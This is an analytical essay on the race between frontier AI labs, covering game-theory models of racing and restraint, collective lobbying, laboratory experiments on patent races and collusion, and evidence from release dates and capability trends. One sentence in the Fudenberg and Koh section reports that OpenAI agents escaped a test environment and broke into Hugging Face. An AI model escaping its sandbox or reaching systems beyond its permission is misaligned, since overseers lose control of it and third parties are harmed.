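In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that choose their development speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed *g*, between 0 and 1. Only when the more capable firm exceeds what safety knowledge can handle can a disaster strike, at any time, and end both firms' profits. A firm's profit rises at rate *α* with its own capability and falls at a lower rate *β* with its rival's.

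Pacing here means advancing at the same rate as safety knowledge. Racing is faster by 1 − *g*. If both firms race, their profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) than if both pace. A firm whose rival races anyway gains more from racing, (1 − *g*)*α*, because its choice does not affect the rival's speed. The firms' behavior depends on how these gains compare with the effective hazard, the constant rate of disaster that would make racing as unattractive as it is in the model. The last column gives the ranges for *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5.

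| Effective hazard | Possible outcomes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | Racing; the firms cannot sustain permanent pacing | Below 0.5 |
| Between the two values | Racing or pacing | 0.5 to 1 |
| Above (1 − *g*)*α* | Pacing; racing in all circumstances is no longer an equilibrium | Above 1 |

In the middle range, both firms would be better off pacing, but neither can bring this about alone. Fudenberg and Koh calculate that, at an effective hazard of 0.9, a firm with a small lead earns 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit if it slows down while its rival keeps racing, compared with 0.3448 if it races too. This small difference is enough to make the leader race.

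The race between frontier AI labs is more like a stag hunt than a prisoner's dilemma. In a stag hunt, each player prefers to cooperate if it expects the other to. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) notes that the political scientist Robert Jervis analysed the security dilemma between states as both games. The distinction matters because, in a stag hunt, a change in what the labs expect of each other could be enough to end the race.

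Fudenberg and Koh also show how the threat of a race can support restraint. Both firms pace, but if either deviates, both race forever. When each firm sees the other's speed immediately, a firm that deviates gains almost no time before its rival responds. The firms can then sustain pacing whenever both prefer it to a race, provided the risk is in the range where mutual racing is a credible punishment.

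Hidden models weaken this threat. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that a firm keeps new capabilities internal for a fixed delay, after which it deploys them and its rival can see them. A firm that races in secret builds a lead equal to the delay multiplied by 1 − *g*, and keeps that lead even after the rival starts racing. In the middle range of risk, pacing is therefore possible only if the delay is short enough. With the numbers in the table, a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard of 0.9 above the safety threshold, their formula gives a maximum delay of 0.61 units of time. At a hazard of 0.6, the maximum is only 0.09. One unit is long enough that a firm racing while its rival stood still would multiply its profit by about seven.

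If the risk is above the middle range, firms can sustain pacing however long the delay, but if it is below that range, they can't sustain pacing even without a delay. Fudenberg and Koh suggest letting outside evaluators such as METR, an organisation that tests AI models, follow the labs' internal progress. One weakness of their analysis is its assumption that a hidden model creates no danger until its owner deploys it. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had escaped from a test environment.

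### Monitoring and trust

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies firms that cannot restart once they stop. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop no later than the point at which a firm would want to stop if its rival's technology were frozen. A firm can safely stop first at that point because its rival will see this and prefer to stop too.

If the news travels slowly enough, racing forever also becomes an equilibrium, in which disaster is certain. In the numerical example, this requires an average delay of more than 15 units of time. The delay must be this long because the example assumes a hazard so high that racing firms survive for only one unit on average. They have so little to gain from racing that stopping can be worthwhile even when the news arrives very late.

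Doubt can do more damage if each firm thinks the other may be a type that never stops. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate levels, the firms may either stop together at once or race forever. When trust is high, a firm benefits from stopping first, and two firms that are both willing to stop become less likely to race forever as trust rises further.

Better monitoring can keep firms from stopping. In the same example, suppose each firm sees an 8 percent chance that its rival is willing to stop. If news that a rival has stopped takes more than about 2.3 units of time to arrive on average, the two can stop together, because waiting for confirmation would be too dangerous. If the average delay is between about 0.56 and 2.3 units, each prefers to wait for proof that the other has stopped, so neither stops. Stopping first becomes worthwhile if the average delay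 is below about 0.56 units.

Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders, concluded from this work that "avoiding death runs on the ability to trust other firms". Firms need less trust when the danger is greater. In the example with immediate news, the chance that the rival is willing to stop must be only about 5 percent if the hazard is 1, but 13 percent if the hazard is 0.6.

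### Why warnings may not slow a rival

Labs might find restraint easier if they agreed about the danger. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, considers two labs that each have a private system for detecting danger. Each lab decides whether to run a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. Because a lab could gain from frightening its rival into slowing down, the rival may suspect exaggeration. Selectively disclosing evidence to make a warning sound more severe can undermine trust in all the evidence labs share. A warning is most credible when the rival is close to being able to verify it independently.

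The labs can also fall into what the paper calls a hysteresis trap. Each lab fears losing its place in the race, so it sets too high a risk threshold for acting, and even a compelling warning fails to produce joint action.

A lab's safety warning may lead a rival to speed up even if the rival believes it. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a case in which the evidence of danger is verified, but advanced labs are more likely to find it. A rival that sees a warning therefore infers that it may be falling behind, and speeds up if catching up seems worth the confirmed risk. Labs with the most valuable leads expect this and withhold their warnings more often. Rewarding labs for reporting produces more warnings, but over much of the model's range it also makes rivals more likely to speed up after each one.

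Ding opens with an example from April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its unreleased Claude Mythos Preview model had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing". OpenAI soon expanded its own trusted-access programme for cybersecurity, but that programme had existed since February. Ding acknowledges that public records cannot establish whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule.

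### Why growth is easier to coordinate on

Labs that cannot restrain each other's research may still cooperate in politics, which would be a form of semicollusion. Ivaldi and colleagues model another form, in which firms jointly limit their production capacity to support prices. When demand is weak, these firms may compete on price for a while but still limit capacity.

Cooperation on one matter can intensify competition on another. Suppose that firms jointly raise their profit on each subscription from $10 to $40. A better product that wins a million subscribers is then worth $40 million instead of $10 million, so each firm is willing to spend up to four times as much to develop it. The extra research spending can use up everything they gained from the higher price. Similarly, labs that together defeated a limit on AI development could then race harder.

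The repeated-game condition explains why political cooperation is easier to sustain than a shared slowdown. A lab that secretly speeds up gains an advantage over rivals that hold back. But if a proposed limit would hurt every lab, a lab gains nothing by supporting it, so *D* is no greater than *C*. The lab will oppose the limit even if it doesn't fear retaliation.

A firm that would benefit from a policy may still prefer to let others pay to campaign for it. The economist Mancur Olson analysed this problem in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). When a group wins a favourable policy, every member benefits, including those who contributed nothing. Large groups whose members each have a small stake therefore often fail to organise. Small groups are more likely to succeed, especially if one member's share of the benefit exceeds the whole cost.

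Suppose a bill would cost AI companies $100 million and a $10 million campaign would certainly defeat it. A lab that would bear a quarter of the bill's cost would save $25 million, so it would pay for the campaign alone if necessary. A start-up that would bear 1 percent would save only $1 million, so it would leave the campaign to others. Members of the public who would benefit from the bill face the same problem, since each has too little at stake to pay for lobbying in favor of it.

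If the campaign costs $40 million, no lab would pay for it alone, although all four would gain by splitting the bill. Each lab may then withhold its share in the hope that the others will pay. Olson argued that groups can overcome this by reserving some benefits for members who contribute. A trade association, for example, can give information or legal advice only to contributing members.

Free-riding is a worse problem for restraint than for lobbying. A lab that pays for lobbying loses some money, and its rivals benefit as much as it does. Slowing down alone also benefits rivals, because it makes everyone safer, but the lab loses ground to them.

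Political cooperation between labs becomes harder when a rule would affect them unequally. An expensive licensing system might benefit a large lab if it kept smaller ones out, and a ban on open-weight models would help labs that only sell access to theirs. A lab that would benefit can then profit by abandoning the others' position and supporting the rule. The other labs could threaten to retaliate in another area, since firms that compete in several markets find it easier to collude, but carrying out the threat would mean giving up something they value.

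By Olson's argument, a large lab may pay for a lobbying campaign that helps the whole industry simply because it expects to gain more than it spends. So if several labs share the cost of a campaign that none would have found worth funding alone, that is better evidence of coordination than their all taking the same position.

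## Experiments with human players

The models assume that players calculate well and expect their rivals to do the same. Experimental economists instead give real people the choices in such a model and pay them based on how well they do. They can then change the strength of the competition, the number of rivals or the players' freedom to talk to each other while keeping everything else the same, which nobody can do with the AI industry. Brüggemann and Bizer (2016) reviewed 18 experiments on innovation and regard this ability to observe the counterfactual as the method's particular advantage.

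### A two-player AI race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) asked pairs of people to play rival companies in a race for "technological supremacy". They recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for paid online studies, and 340 finished. The average age was about 28, and 44 percent came from South Africa.

In each round, both players chose at the same time between Safe and Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points immediately, 2.4 against a Safe rival and 2 against an Unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for Safe. Players could see each other's last choice, progress and accumulated risk. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. Whoever had gone further won 100 points, worth £2,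 and tied players split the prize.

Each Unsafe choice added to a player's risk of a setback, which wiped out everything the player had earned in the race. Only players who won or tied could suffer one. The maximum probability of a setback was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the pair, and a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds faced half that maximum. The table shows average earnings in points for players who make the same choice every round, and how often real players chose Unsafe after the first round.

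| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Unsafe against Safe | Safe against Unsafe | Real players' Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 | 56% |

At 10 percent, players face no dilemma, because Unsafe earns a player more whatever the rival does, and two Unsafe players earn slightly more than two Safe ones. At 60 and 90 percent, players limited to these fixed choices face a stag hunt.

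Players can do better by varying their choices. Someone who plays Unsafe once and Safe afterwards finishes half a step ahead of a rival who always plays Safe. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 percent, this raises the player's average earnings from 59 points to about 99. A player with even the smallest lead wins the whole prize, so the pressure to get ahead is probably stronger than in the AI industry.

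Before collecting any data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that players would choose Safe more often at 90 percent than at 60 percent, but they found no difference. Players' willingness to take risks, measured by a choice among six gambles, did not predict Unsafe choices either.

The researchers added the 10 percent version later, after seeing how the first players behaved. Unsafe choices were more common in it than in the 60 percent version, by about a third of a standard deviation, but this is weak evidence that players responded to risk. South Africans made up 69 percent of the 10 percent group and only 23 percent of the 60 percent group. The difference in unsafe choices is not statistically significant in a regression that controls for nationality and other characteristics and allows for similar behaviour within pairs.

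### Ahead, level and behind

The rival's previous choice was the best predictor of what a player did next. The odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after the rival had chosen Unsafe as after the rival had chosen Safe. A player who chose Unsafe half the time after a Safe choice by the rival would therefore choose it about 70 percent of the time after an Unsafe one. Among players who were level, the odds were 1.8 times as high after the rival chose Unsafe for those who had just chosen Safe themselves, and 2.7 times as high for those who had just chosen Unsafe.

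The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third, and each step ahead cut them by about a quarter. This result is barely significant (*p* = 0.048), and it is not significant when the regression omits the player's first-round choice (*p* = 0.113). In the same regression, after a round in which both had chosen Unsafe, each step ahead instead raised the odds by about 23 percent. In a simpler regression, which assumes that position has the same effect in every situation, leaders were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe.

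Some players may have chosen Unsafe because they expected to lose, rather than because they feared falling behind. Under the rules, losers could not suffer a setback, so these players could take the higher payment for Unsafe at no risk. A trailing AI lab is not protected from a catastrophe in this way.

Fernández Domingos and Han did not plan these analyses in advance, and they warn against reading them as cause and effect. For example, a player who always chooses Unsafe will tend to provoke a rival into doing the same, so the player's Unsafe choices will follow the rival's even though the player is not reacting to anything. In another regression, which gives each pair its own baseline, the odds that a player chooses Unsafe are only about a third higher when the rival has chosen Unsafe, and the result narrowly misses statistical significance (*p* = 0.057).

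Players were paired at random, and no new chip or discovery sped up both at once, so the matching within pairs probably came partly from players reacting to each other. Both racing and tacit coordination on restraint require such reactions. A player who copies the rival's last move plays Safe after Safe and Unsafe after Unsafe, which Fernández Domingos and Han compare to tit-for-tat in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Restraint often failed even with only two players who could see everything the other did, and this favours the racing explanation. It is moderate evidence at best, because the players could not talk and the prize was so lopsided.

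The experiment cannot show how much of the speed came from rivalry, because every player had a rival. Unsafe paid more in each round regardless, so people playing alone might have chosen it too. The experiment could have measured the effect of rivalry by awarding the prize by coin toss in some pairs, as in Gan's no-contest case.

### Patent races in the laboratory

Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues (2014), in *The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation*, varied the strength of competition between paired players. Each player could pay for a chance to move one technological step forward. A player who was ahead took the whole profit. Players who were level split all of that profit in one version, split half of it in another, and got nothing in a third. The less they could earn by staying level, the more they invested in getting ahead. This is the clearest experimental support for racing,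 because only the change in competition caused the extra investment.

Players who were behind, however, invested less when competition was stronger, especially if the game was likely to end soon. Catching up was worth less to them because level players earned little. Total innovation still rose. The experiment therefore favours the racing explanation quite strongly for frontier labs that are nearly level, but it gives little reason to expect a lab that has fallen well behind to race.

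Other experiments have tested how effort depends on position in the race. Harris and Vickers had predicted that leaders would work harder than followers and that effort would rise as the gap narrowed. Zizzo's *Racing with Uncertainty* (2002) tested their model and found only limited support. Leaders invested no more than followers unless the followers were far behind, and the race did not become more like a monopoly as the gap widened. Tied players did invest more near the end, but players in general invested more as they progressed, which the theory does not explain.

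*Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025) found a closer match with theory in a simpler race, in which the first player to collect 16 points won. Its 94 participants ran 470 races and could buy zero, one or two points per round. On average they bought about 1.7 when level, 1.5 when ahead and 0.9 when behind. Players who started ahead won about 95 percent of the time. In theory, a follower two points behind should quit and let the leader ease off, so that neither wastes money. Players in unequal races still wasted some, though less than those who started level.

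Close rivals can compete hard for reasons other than a wish to win. In *Understanding Perpetual R and D Races*, Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo (2008) also found that investment was highest when rivals were close, but concluded that rivalry as such had little to do with it. The pattern was explained by a model of players who sometimes make mistakes, but make costly ones less often. In *Self-Reinforcing Market Dominance*, an experiment on cost-cutting investment, Halbheer, Fehr and colleagues (2008) found that players invested more than the game's equilibrium predicts. Laboratory races may therefore exaggerate how hard careful companies would compete.

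Aghion and colleagues cite a 1988 experiment by Isaac and Reynolds in which adding contestants reduced each player's investment but raised the total. This result agrees with Loury's model of patent races but not with Gan's, which adds a shared danger.

Players can also hold back together. Silipo (2005), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Patent Races*, let them do their research jointly. In the model, firms that cooperate move slowly towards the discovery, and they never cooperate when the leader is more than one step ahead. Results from 86 races matched these predictions broadly but not exactly. Kassab and Xie note that players who started level were more likely to cooperate, but stopped cooperating as they approached the finishing line. This is modest evidence that close rivals can restrain their research. It also suggests that labs would find restraint hardest when they believe a decisive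 breakthrough is near, which is when the safety argument for slowing down is strongest.

### How many rivals can hold back without talking

Most experiments on tacit coordination concern production, not research. Each player runs a firm in a Cournot market, where firms choose how much to sell and the price falls as total sales rise. Players can coordinate by selling less, which keeps the price up. The benchmark is the Nash equilibrium, the output expected without coordination.

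*Two are Few and Four are Many* (Huck, Normann and Oechssler, 2001) reviews earlier experiments of this kind and reports new ones with groups of two to five players.

| Firms | Typical result |
|---|---|
| Two | Some collusion |
| Three | Output near the Nash equilibrium |
| Four or five | No collusion; output at or above the Nash equilibrium |

More time doesn't seem to lead larger groups to collude. An earlier study had found that markets became more collusive when play continued for 1,200 periods. Oechssler, Roomets and Roth repeated the experiment and got the same result with two firms, but none of their four-firm markets became permanently collusive. Average output stayed above the Nash equilibrium.

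Frontier AI has four leading labs, which puts it on the side of this line where tacit coordination is less likely. This is the strongest experimental evidence against tacit coordination on restraint. It is not decisive, because players in these markets gained only money by holding back, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's model a shared danger makes restraint easier.

### What talking changes

Fonseca and Normann (2012), in *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion*, studied groups of two, four, six and eight firms that competed on price. Talking raised profits in groups of every size, and medium-sized groups gained the most. Players also kept colluding after the experimenters stopped them from communicating. So a few conversations might produce a long period of restraint that looks tacit to anyone who observes only the later behaviour.

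*Why Factors Facilitating Collusion May Not Predict Cartel Occurrence* (Fonseca, Li and Normann, 2018) reports a second experiment, in which groups of two, four and six players chose quantities instead of prices. Without communication, two firms colluded more easily than larger groups. When players could exchange non-binding written messages, the number of firms no longer made a significant difference. Communication therefore helped larger groups more, which may help to explain the size of the prosecuted cartels that Davies described.

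The kind of communication affects how well players coordinate. *The Relative Efficacy of Price Announcements and Express Communication for Collusion* compares free written discussion with announcements of intended prices that firms need not honour. Announcements helped players coordinate on a high price only in markets with two firms that were alike. A chief executive's public statement that their lab would slow down if others did is more like an announcement than a discussion. This evidence suggests that such statements alone would probably not get four unequal labs to slow down.

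Communication between rivals also reduces effort in contests. In *Leadership and Communication in a Group Contest*, groups competed for a prize, and having a leader tended to increase their investment. Investment fell when the leaders of rival groups could communicate. Together, these experiments fairly strongly support the view that labs could restrain themselves through an explicit agreement, but they provide no evidence that the labs have made one.

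### From players to companies

Winning the race earned a player £2 in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment and five Canadian dollars, before costs, in Kassab and Xie's. A person may accept a high risk of losing £2 but not the same risk to a company, let alone to other people's lives. So the finding that players took as many risks at 90 percent as at 60 is a poor guide to how labs would respond to a serious warning.

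Companies also decide differently from individuals recruited online. Boards, lawyers and investors can restrain a reckless executive or press a cautious one to move faster. Experienced managers may also behave differently from the usual participants. *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* describes a 2014 study by Waichman and colleagues in which pairs colluded more often than groups of three when players could not communicate. This difference was not statistically significant among the managers in the study.

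Players in these experiments know the size of the prize, how each choice affects their risk and usually how far ahead their rival is. Labs have to guess at all three, so restraint should be harder for them than for players.

Labs interact for longer than the players did, however, which makes coordination easier. Fernández Domingos and Han's races averaged fewer than ten rounds, and Kassab and Xie matched players with new, anonymous opponents after each race so nobody could build a reputation. Labs know who their rivals are and, like Perth's petrol retailers, have years to learn how they respond. The failure of four strangers to coordinate in an experiment makes tacit restraint among four labs unlikely but doesn't rule it out.

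The direction of an effect is more likely to carry over to AI development than its size. Level rivals probably invest more when staying level pays less, whether the prize is a few pounds or billions. But none of these experiments tests coordination on growth, which would require players who compete with each other and can also pay to defeat a rule that would slow them all.

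## Release dates and capability trends

Players in the race experiments could see what their rivals chose. Outsiders know much less about what happens inside AI labs, but they know when each lab launches a model. Launches often cluster, as they would in a race, but chance, a shared calendar or new chips could also explain the clustering.

### Launches close together

OpenAI presented its GPT-4o model on 13 May 2024, the day before Google opened I/O, its annual developer conference. Google had announced the conference date months earlier, so it was not reacting to OpenAI. OpenAI may have chosen its date to draw attention away from Google, but that would not show that it built the model any faster.

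In late 2025, four labs launched five models in 30 days. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 on 12 November, xAI released Grok 4.1 on 17 November, Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November, and OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December. Development takes months, so no lab could have built its model in response to another's launch a few days earlier, but a lab with a nearly finished model could have launched it sooner than planned. The same reasoning applies to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were both released on 5 February 2026.

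*The Release Clock* (Segreto, 2026) counted 67 flagship models that seven American and Chinese labs released between March 2023 and mid-July 2026. The average time between one launch and the next, by any of the seven, fell from 38 days in 2023 to 29 in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 8 in the first half of 2026. Much of this fall came from more labs releasing flagship models, but individual labs also launched more often. Anthropic roughly halved its average gap in 2025 and again in early 2026, while OpenAI cut its gap by half and then by a third.

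Google did not keep up with its rivals. Its average gap between releases grew in 2026, and Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) notes that the model announced on 30 September was Google's first proprietary model above the smaller Flash class in over seven months. If rivals' launches quickly prompted a lab to release its own models, Google should have released a flagship much sooner.

### How many coincidences to expect

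Suppose that two labs each release 12 models a year on random dates. Each release by one lab can be paired with any of the other's, which makes 144 pairs. The releases in a pair land within three days of each other if the second falls in the seven-day window centred on the first, which has a probability of 7/365. The expected number of near-coincidences is therefore

12 × 12 × 7 / 365 ≈ 2.8 per year.

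Chance alone would produce four or more close launches in about 30 percent of years, so a handful in one year is unremarkable. It would produce seven or more in only about 2 percent of years.

The table applies the same calculation to Segreto's average gaps for the two labs that launch most often.

| Period | OpenAI's average gap | Anthropic's average gap | Expected near-coincidences per year |
|---|---|---|---|
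| 2024 | 103 days | 116 days | 0.2 |
| 2025 | 52 days | 55 days | 0.9 |
| First half of 2026 | 35 days | 29 days | 2.5 |

The expected number of close launches rose about twelvefold because both labs launched more often, so an increase in close launches from 2024 to 2026 does not by itself show that the labs had begun to watch each other more closely. At the 2026 rates, OpenAI and Anthropic would launch on the same working day by chance about once every two years, so their paired launch in February is weak evidence of either competition or coordination.

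Adding labs increases the count further. Four labs make six pairs, so if each released 12 models a year there would be about 17 near-coincidences a year, or one every three weeks.

Real launch dates are not random. Labs seldom launch at weekends, but this does not affect the calculation, because any seven-day window contains each day of the week once. Seasonal clustering does affect it. If each lab made half of its 12 releases in the same three months, perhaps because of conferences, the expected number would rise from 2.8 to 3.7.

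Shared hardware cycles could have a similar effect, because labs that receive a new generation of chips in the same quarter may start and finish large training runs at about the same time.

The count also depends heavily on what qualifies as a release. If smaller updates double each lab's total to 24, the expected number of near-coincidences quadruples to 11. Segreto left out image and video models and counted models launched together as one release. But Segreto attributes part of the acceleration to labs releasing smaller improvements as they go instead of saving everything for a yearly flagship, so the releases of 2026 are not quite the same kind of event as those of 2024.

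Researchers could test this more fairly by choosing the list of releases and the three-day window before looking for coincidences. They could then shift one lab's calendar by a few weeks, count the coincidences again, and repeat this with many shifts. This would preserve how often each lab launches and, roughly, its busy seasons. If the real calendar had more coincidences than nearly all the shifted ones, chance would be an unlikely explanation, but a common cause would still be possible. To show that one lab reacted to another, researchers would need to know when the reacting lab had planned to launch and why it changed the date.

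### The "code red" at OpenAI

OpenAI's release of GPT-5.2 is the best-documented case of a lab reacting to a rival. On 1 December 2025, less than two weeks after Google released Gemini 3, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" in a memo to employees. Goldman (2025) reports in *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* that Altman wanted more resources for improving ChatGPT and was willing to delay other work, including plans for advertising. In the memo, Altman promised that OpenAI would release a new reasoning model the following week and said that the model beat Gemini 3 in internal tests.

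The memo first became public through a leak, but other reporters had their own sources for it. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) confirmed that Altman had called for a "surge" on ChatGPT and listed AI agents among the delayed projects.

Whether the memo changed the release date is less certain. Sun (2025) cites a report by The Verge that OpenAI had scheduled GPT-5.2 for later in December and moved it forward to 9 December. The model came out on 11 December, so if it was originally due that month, OpenAI brought it forward by at most 20 days. Some employees reportedly wanted more time to improve the model, according to *OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after ‘code red’ memo*.

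OpenAI denied that it had moved the release date because of Google. Fidji Simo, who ran its consumer products and other applications, told reporters that the code red "helps with the release of this model" but was not the reason for launching it that week. Kahn (2025) reports in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* that OpenAI had worked on the model for many months and that selected customers had been testing it for several weeks. As Kahn points out, this means OpenAI must have completed the model before the memo.

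The Verge's sources were anonymous, and Simo had a reason to deny that a safety-sensitive product was rushed. The reports are moderate evidence that a rival's launch led OpenAI to release GPT-5.2 days or weeks earlier, as Qi's model of release timing would predict. They are not evidence that Google made OpenAI build it faster, because GPT-5.2 was finished before Altman declared the code red.

The evidence that OpenAI moved resources is much stronger, because Simo confirmed that ChatGPT received more, but those resources came from other projects. A lab already using all its staff and computing power can speed up one project only by slowing another, so the code red may not have increased OpenAI's overall research pace. OpenAI was defending its position with customers, and labs that coordinate on growth would still compete for customers.

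The episode counts against coordination on restraint. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 only six days before Google released Gemini 3, which suggests that the labs had not been holding back. Without that earlier restraint, the code red can't be interpreted as OpenAI punishing Google for breaking a tacit agreement.

The threat to ChatGPT may also have been smaller than it looked. Windows Central's *Gemini 3 launch had less of an impact on ChatGPT* reports that Gemini 3 did less damage than Altman had feared, and that OpenAI planned to end the code red in January. A lab has to respond before it knows how many customers a rival will take, so its reaction depends on its leaders' fears as well as the rival's achievements.

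Google had declared a code red of its own after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Goldman quotes Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, as saying in 2025 that "in a different world" Google would probably have launched a chatbot a few months later. Pichai added that Google's version still had many problems at the time. He apparently meant a world in which OpenAI had not gone first, though the remark is ambiguous. If so, Google already had most of the technology, and ChatGPT mainly affected when Google released it to the public.

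### A launch that a lab delayed

Safety testing conflicted with Anthropic's competitive schedule for launching Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. Bloomberg Businessweek reports that days before the planned release, the company's safety staff became concerned that the model could help people create biological weapons. At the time, Anthropic was hurrying to keep pace with competitors and closing an investment round that valued it at more than $60 billion.

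The testers offered to work through the night and finish within 72 hours so the company could keep to its schedule. Amodei told them they would not do a good job that way and should take longer. After almost a week, they concluded the model was less dangerous than they had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly later than planned.

Amodei called the delay "painful" because of the competition. This supports the view that rivals put pressure on release dates, but it doesn't show that a rival brought this launch forward, since the launch was delayed. The account also comes largely from Amodei, who had an interest in presenting Anthropic as careful. The delay lasted only days, and a lab may accept a short delay for safety testing but refuse one long enough for a competitor to overtake it.

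### Whether stronger rivals lead to stronger models

Labs could respond to each other in what they build as well as when they release it. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026) tested this in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, using data from LM Arena, a website where people compare answers from two AI models and vote for the better one. LM Arena uses the votes to give each model an Elo rating, similar to a chess player's, overall and in categories such as coding and mathematics.

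The data cover 422 models from 59 organisations between March 2024 and September 2026. For the main test, Raman and colleagues used 12 developers that had replaced their top-rated model often enough. These developers made 106 replacements, each measured in eight categories, which gave 848 observations. For each observation, the researchers compared how much the developer improved in that category with how far its old model had trailed the best rival there. They allowed for each developer's usual strengths and for differences between categories in each quarter.

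Developers improved most where they lagged. A gap 10 points larger predicted 4.8 points of additional improvement. The relationship was positive for 10 of the 12 developers, and in both halves when Raman and colleagues split the replacements in two. Random error in the ratings could create a similar pattern, because a model that scored too low by chance would appear both to lag and then to improve. They estimated that this error accounted for only a small part of the effect.

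A lab that ignored its rivals completely could still produce this pattern, even though it looks like a reaction to them. If a lab's model is unusually weak at coding, its gap to the best rival will be large, and the lab's next model will probably return to its usual standard even if nobody there looks at the rankings.

Raman and colleagues therefore separated the two parts of the gap, predicting each new model's rating from the old model's rating and, separately, from the best rival's. The estimated effect of a 10-point stronger rival was −0.78 points (coefficient −0.078, standard error 0.116), with a 95 percent confidence interval from about −3 to +1.5 points. A small positive reaction is therefore possible, but there is no evidence in the data that a stronger rival leads to a stronger next model.

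This is modest evidence against a race in which labs aim their research at whatever their rivals do best, but not against racing in general, because the calculation removes anything that raised all developers' ratings in the same quarter. The estimate would not show, for example, whether Gemini 3 had led every lab to work harder on everything.

The result also concerns capability levels, not launch dates, so a lab that responded to a rival by releasing the same model three weeks early would receive roughly the same rating. Raman and colleagues' finding is therefore compatible with the reports about GPT-5.2, and together they suggest that rivals affect when a lab launches a model more than how good the model is.

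Raman and colleagues also found that AI models have become closer in quality. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the top-rated model and the tenth-rated one fell by 53 percent, and the number of developers within 100 points of the leader rose 2.4-fold. According to patent-race models and the theory of tacit coordination, these changes should intensify racing and make restraint harder to sustain.

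Being close to the top also seems to matter to customers. On OpenRouter, a service through which developers use many companies' models, models within 150 points of the leader accounted for 70 percent of usage. But between January 2025 and August 2026, usage spread across 2.7 times as many companies, by a measure that gives more weight to the larger ones. A lab therefore gains from staying near the front, but this evidence gives little support to theories in which the first to arrive takes nearly everything.

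### Faster progress and its causes

The labs' models have been improving faster, and a race is only one possible reason. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, combines results from many tests into a single capability index. The best score on it grew almost twice as fast in the two years from April 2024 as in the two years before. The speed-up roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three of four measures and reasoning models had improved two to three times as fast as other models.

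A new technique that all the labs could use would be a common cause. In a late comment on the thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the blogger nostalgebraist argues that it reached the labs at different times. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Each lab sped up once, and Anthropic may have adopted later what OpenAI had already learned. A common cause of this kind need not make launch dates cluster.

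This spread of techniques also makes it harder to tell a common cause from a race. Anthropic might have adopted reasoning training because OpenAI had overtaken it, or because the method worked and Anthropic would have wanted it anyway, and the dates are consistent with both explanations.

More recent evidence comes from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. In November 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) disclosed the pretraining losses of 13 OpenAI models, measured on the company's own code. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that the figures would show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood.

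Two days later, in an analysis for METR titled *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss, on a logarithmic scale, had fallen by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since then. The new rate is 7.1 times the old one, so OpenAI now makes what used to be a year's progress in less than two months.

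gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, objects to crediting AI that helps with research for OpenAI's sudden improvement, because the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, the sharp bend in the data reflects OpenAI solving an old problem and catching up, rather than something new that speeds up every lab. gw offers this only as the default explanation, which others should have to disprove.

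Loss is also an incomplete measure of capability. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it does not reflect reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which a model learns by trial and error to solve problems and act as an assistant. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Techkoll (2026) reports in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* that broader capability indexes do not show the sharp break of early 2026 either. METR's researchers hypothesize that models may differ in how well they use longer answers.

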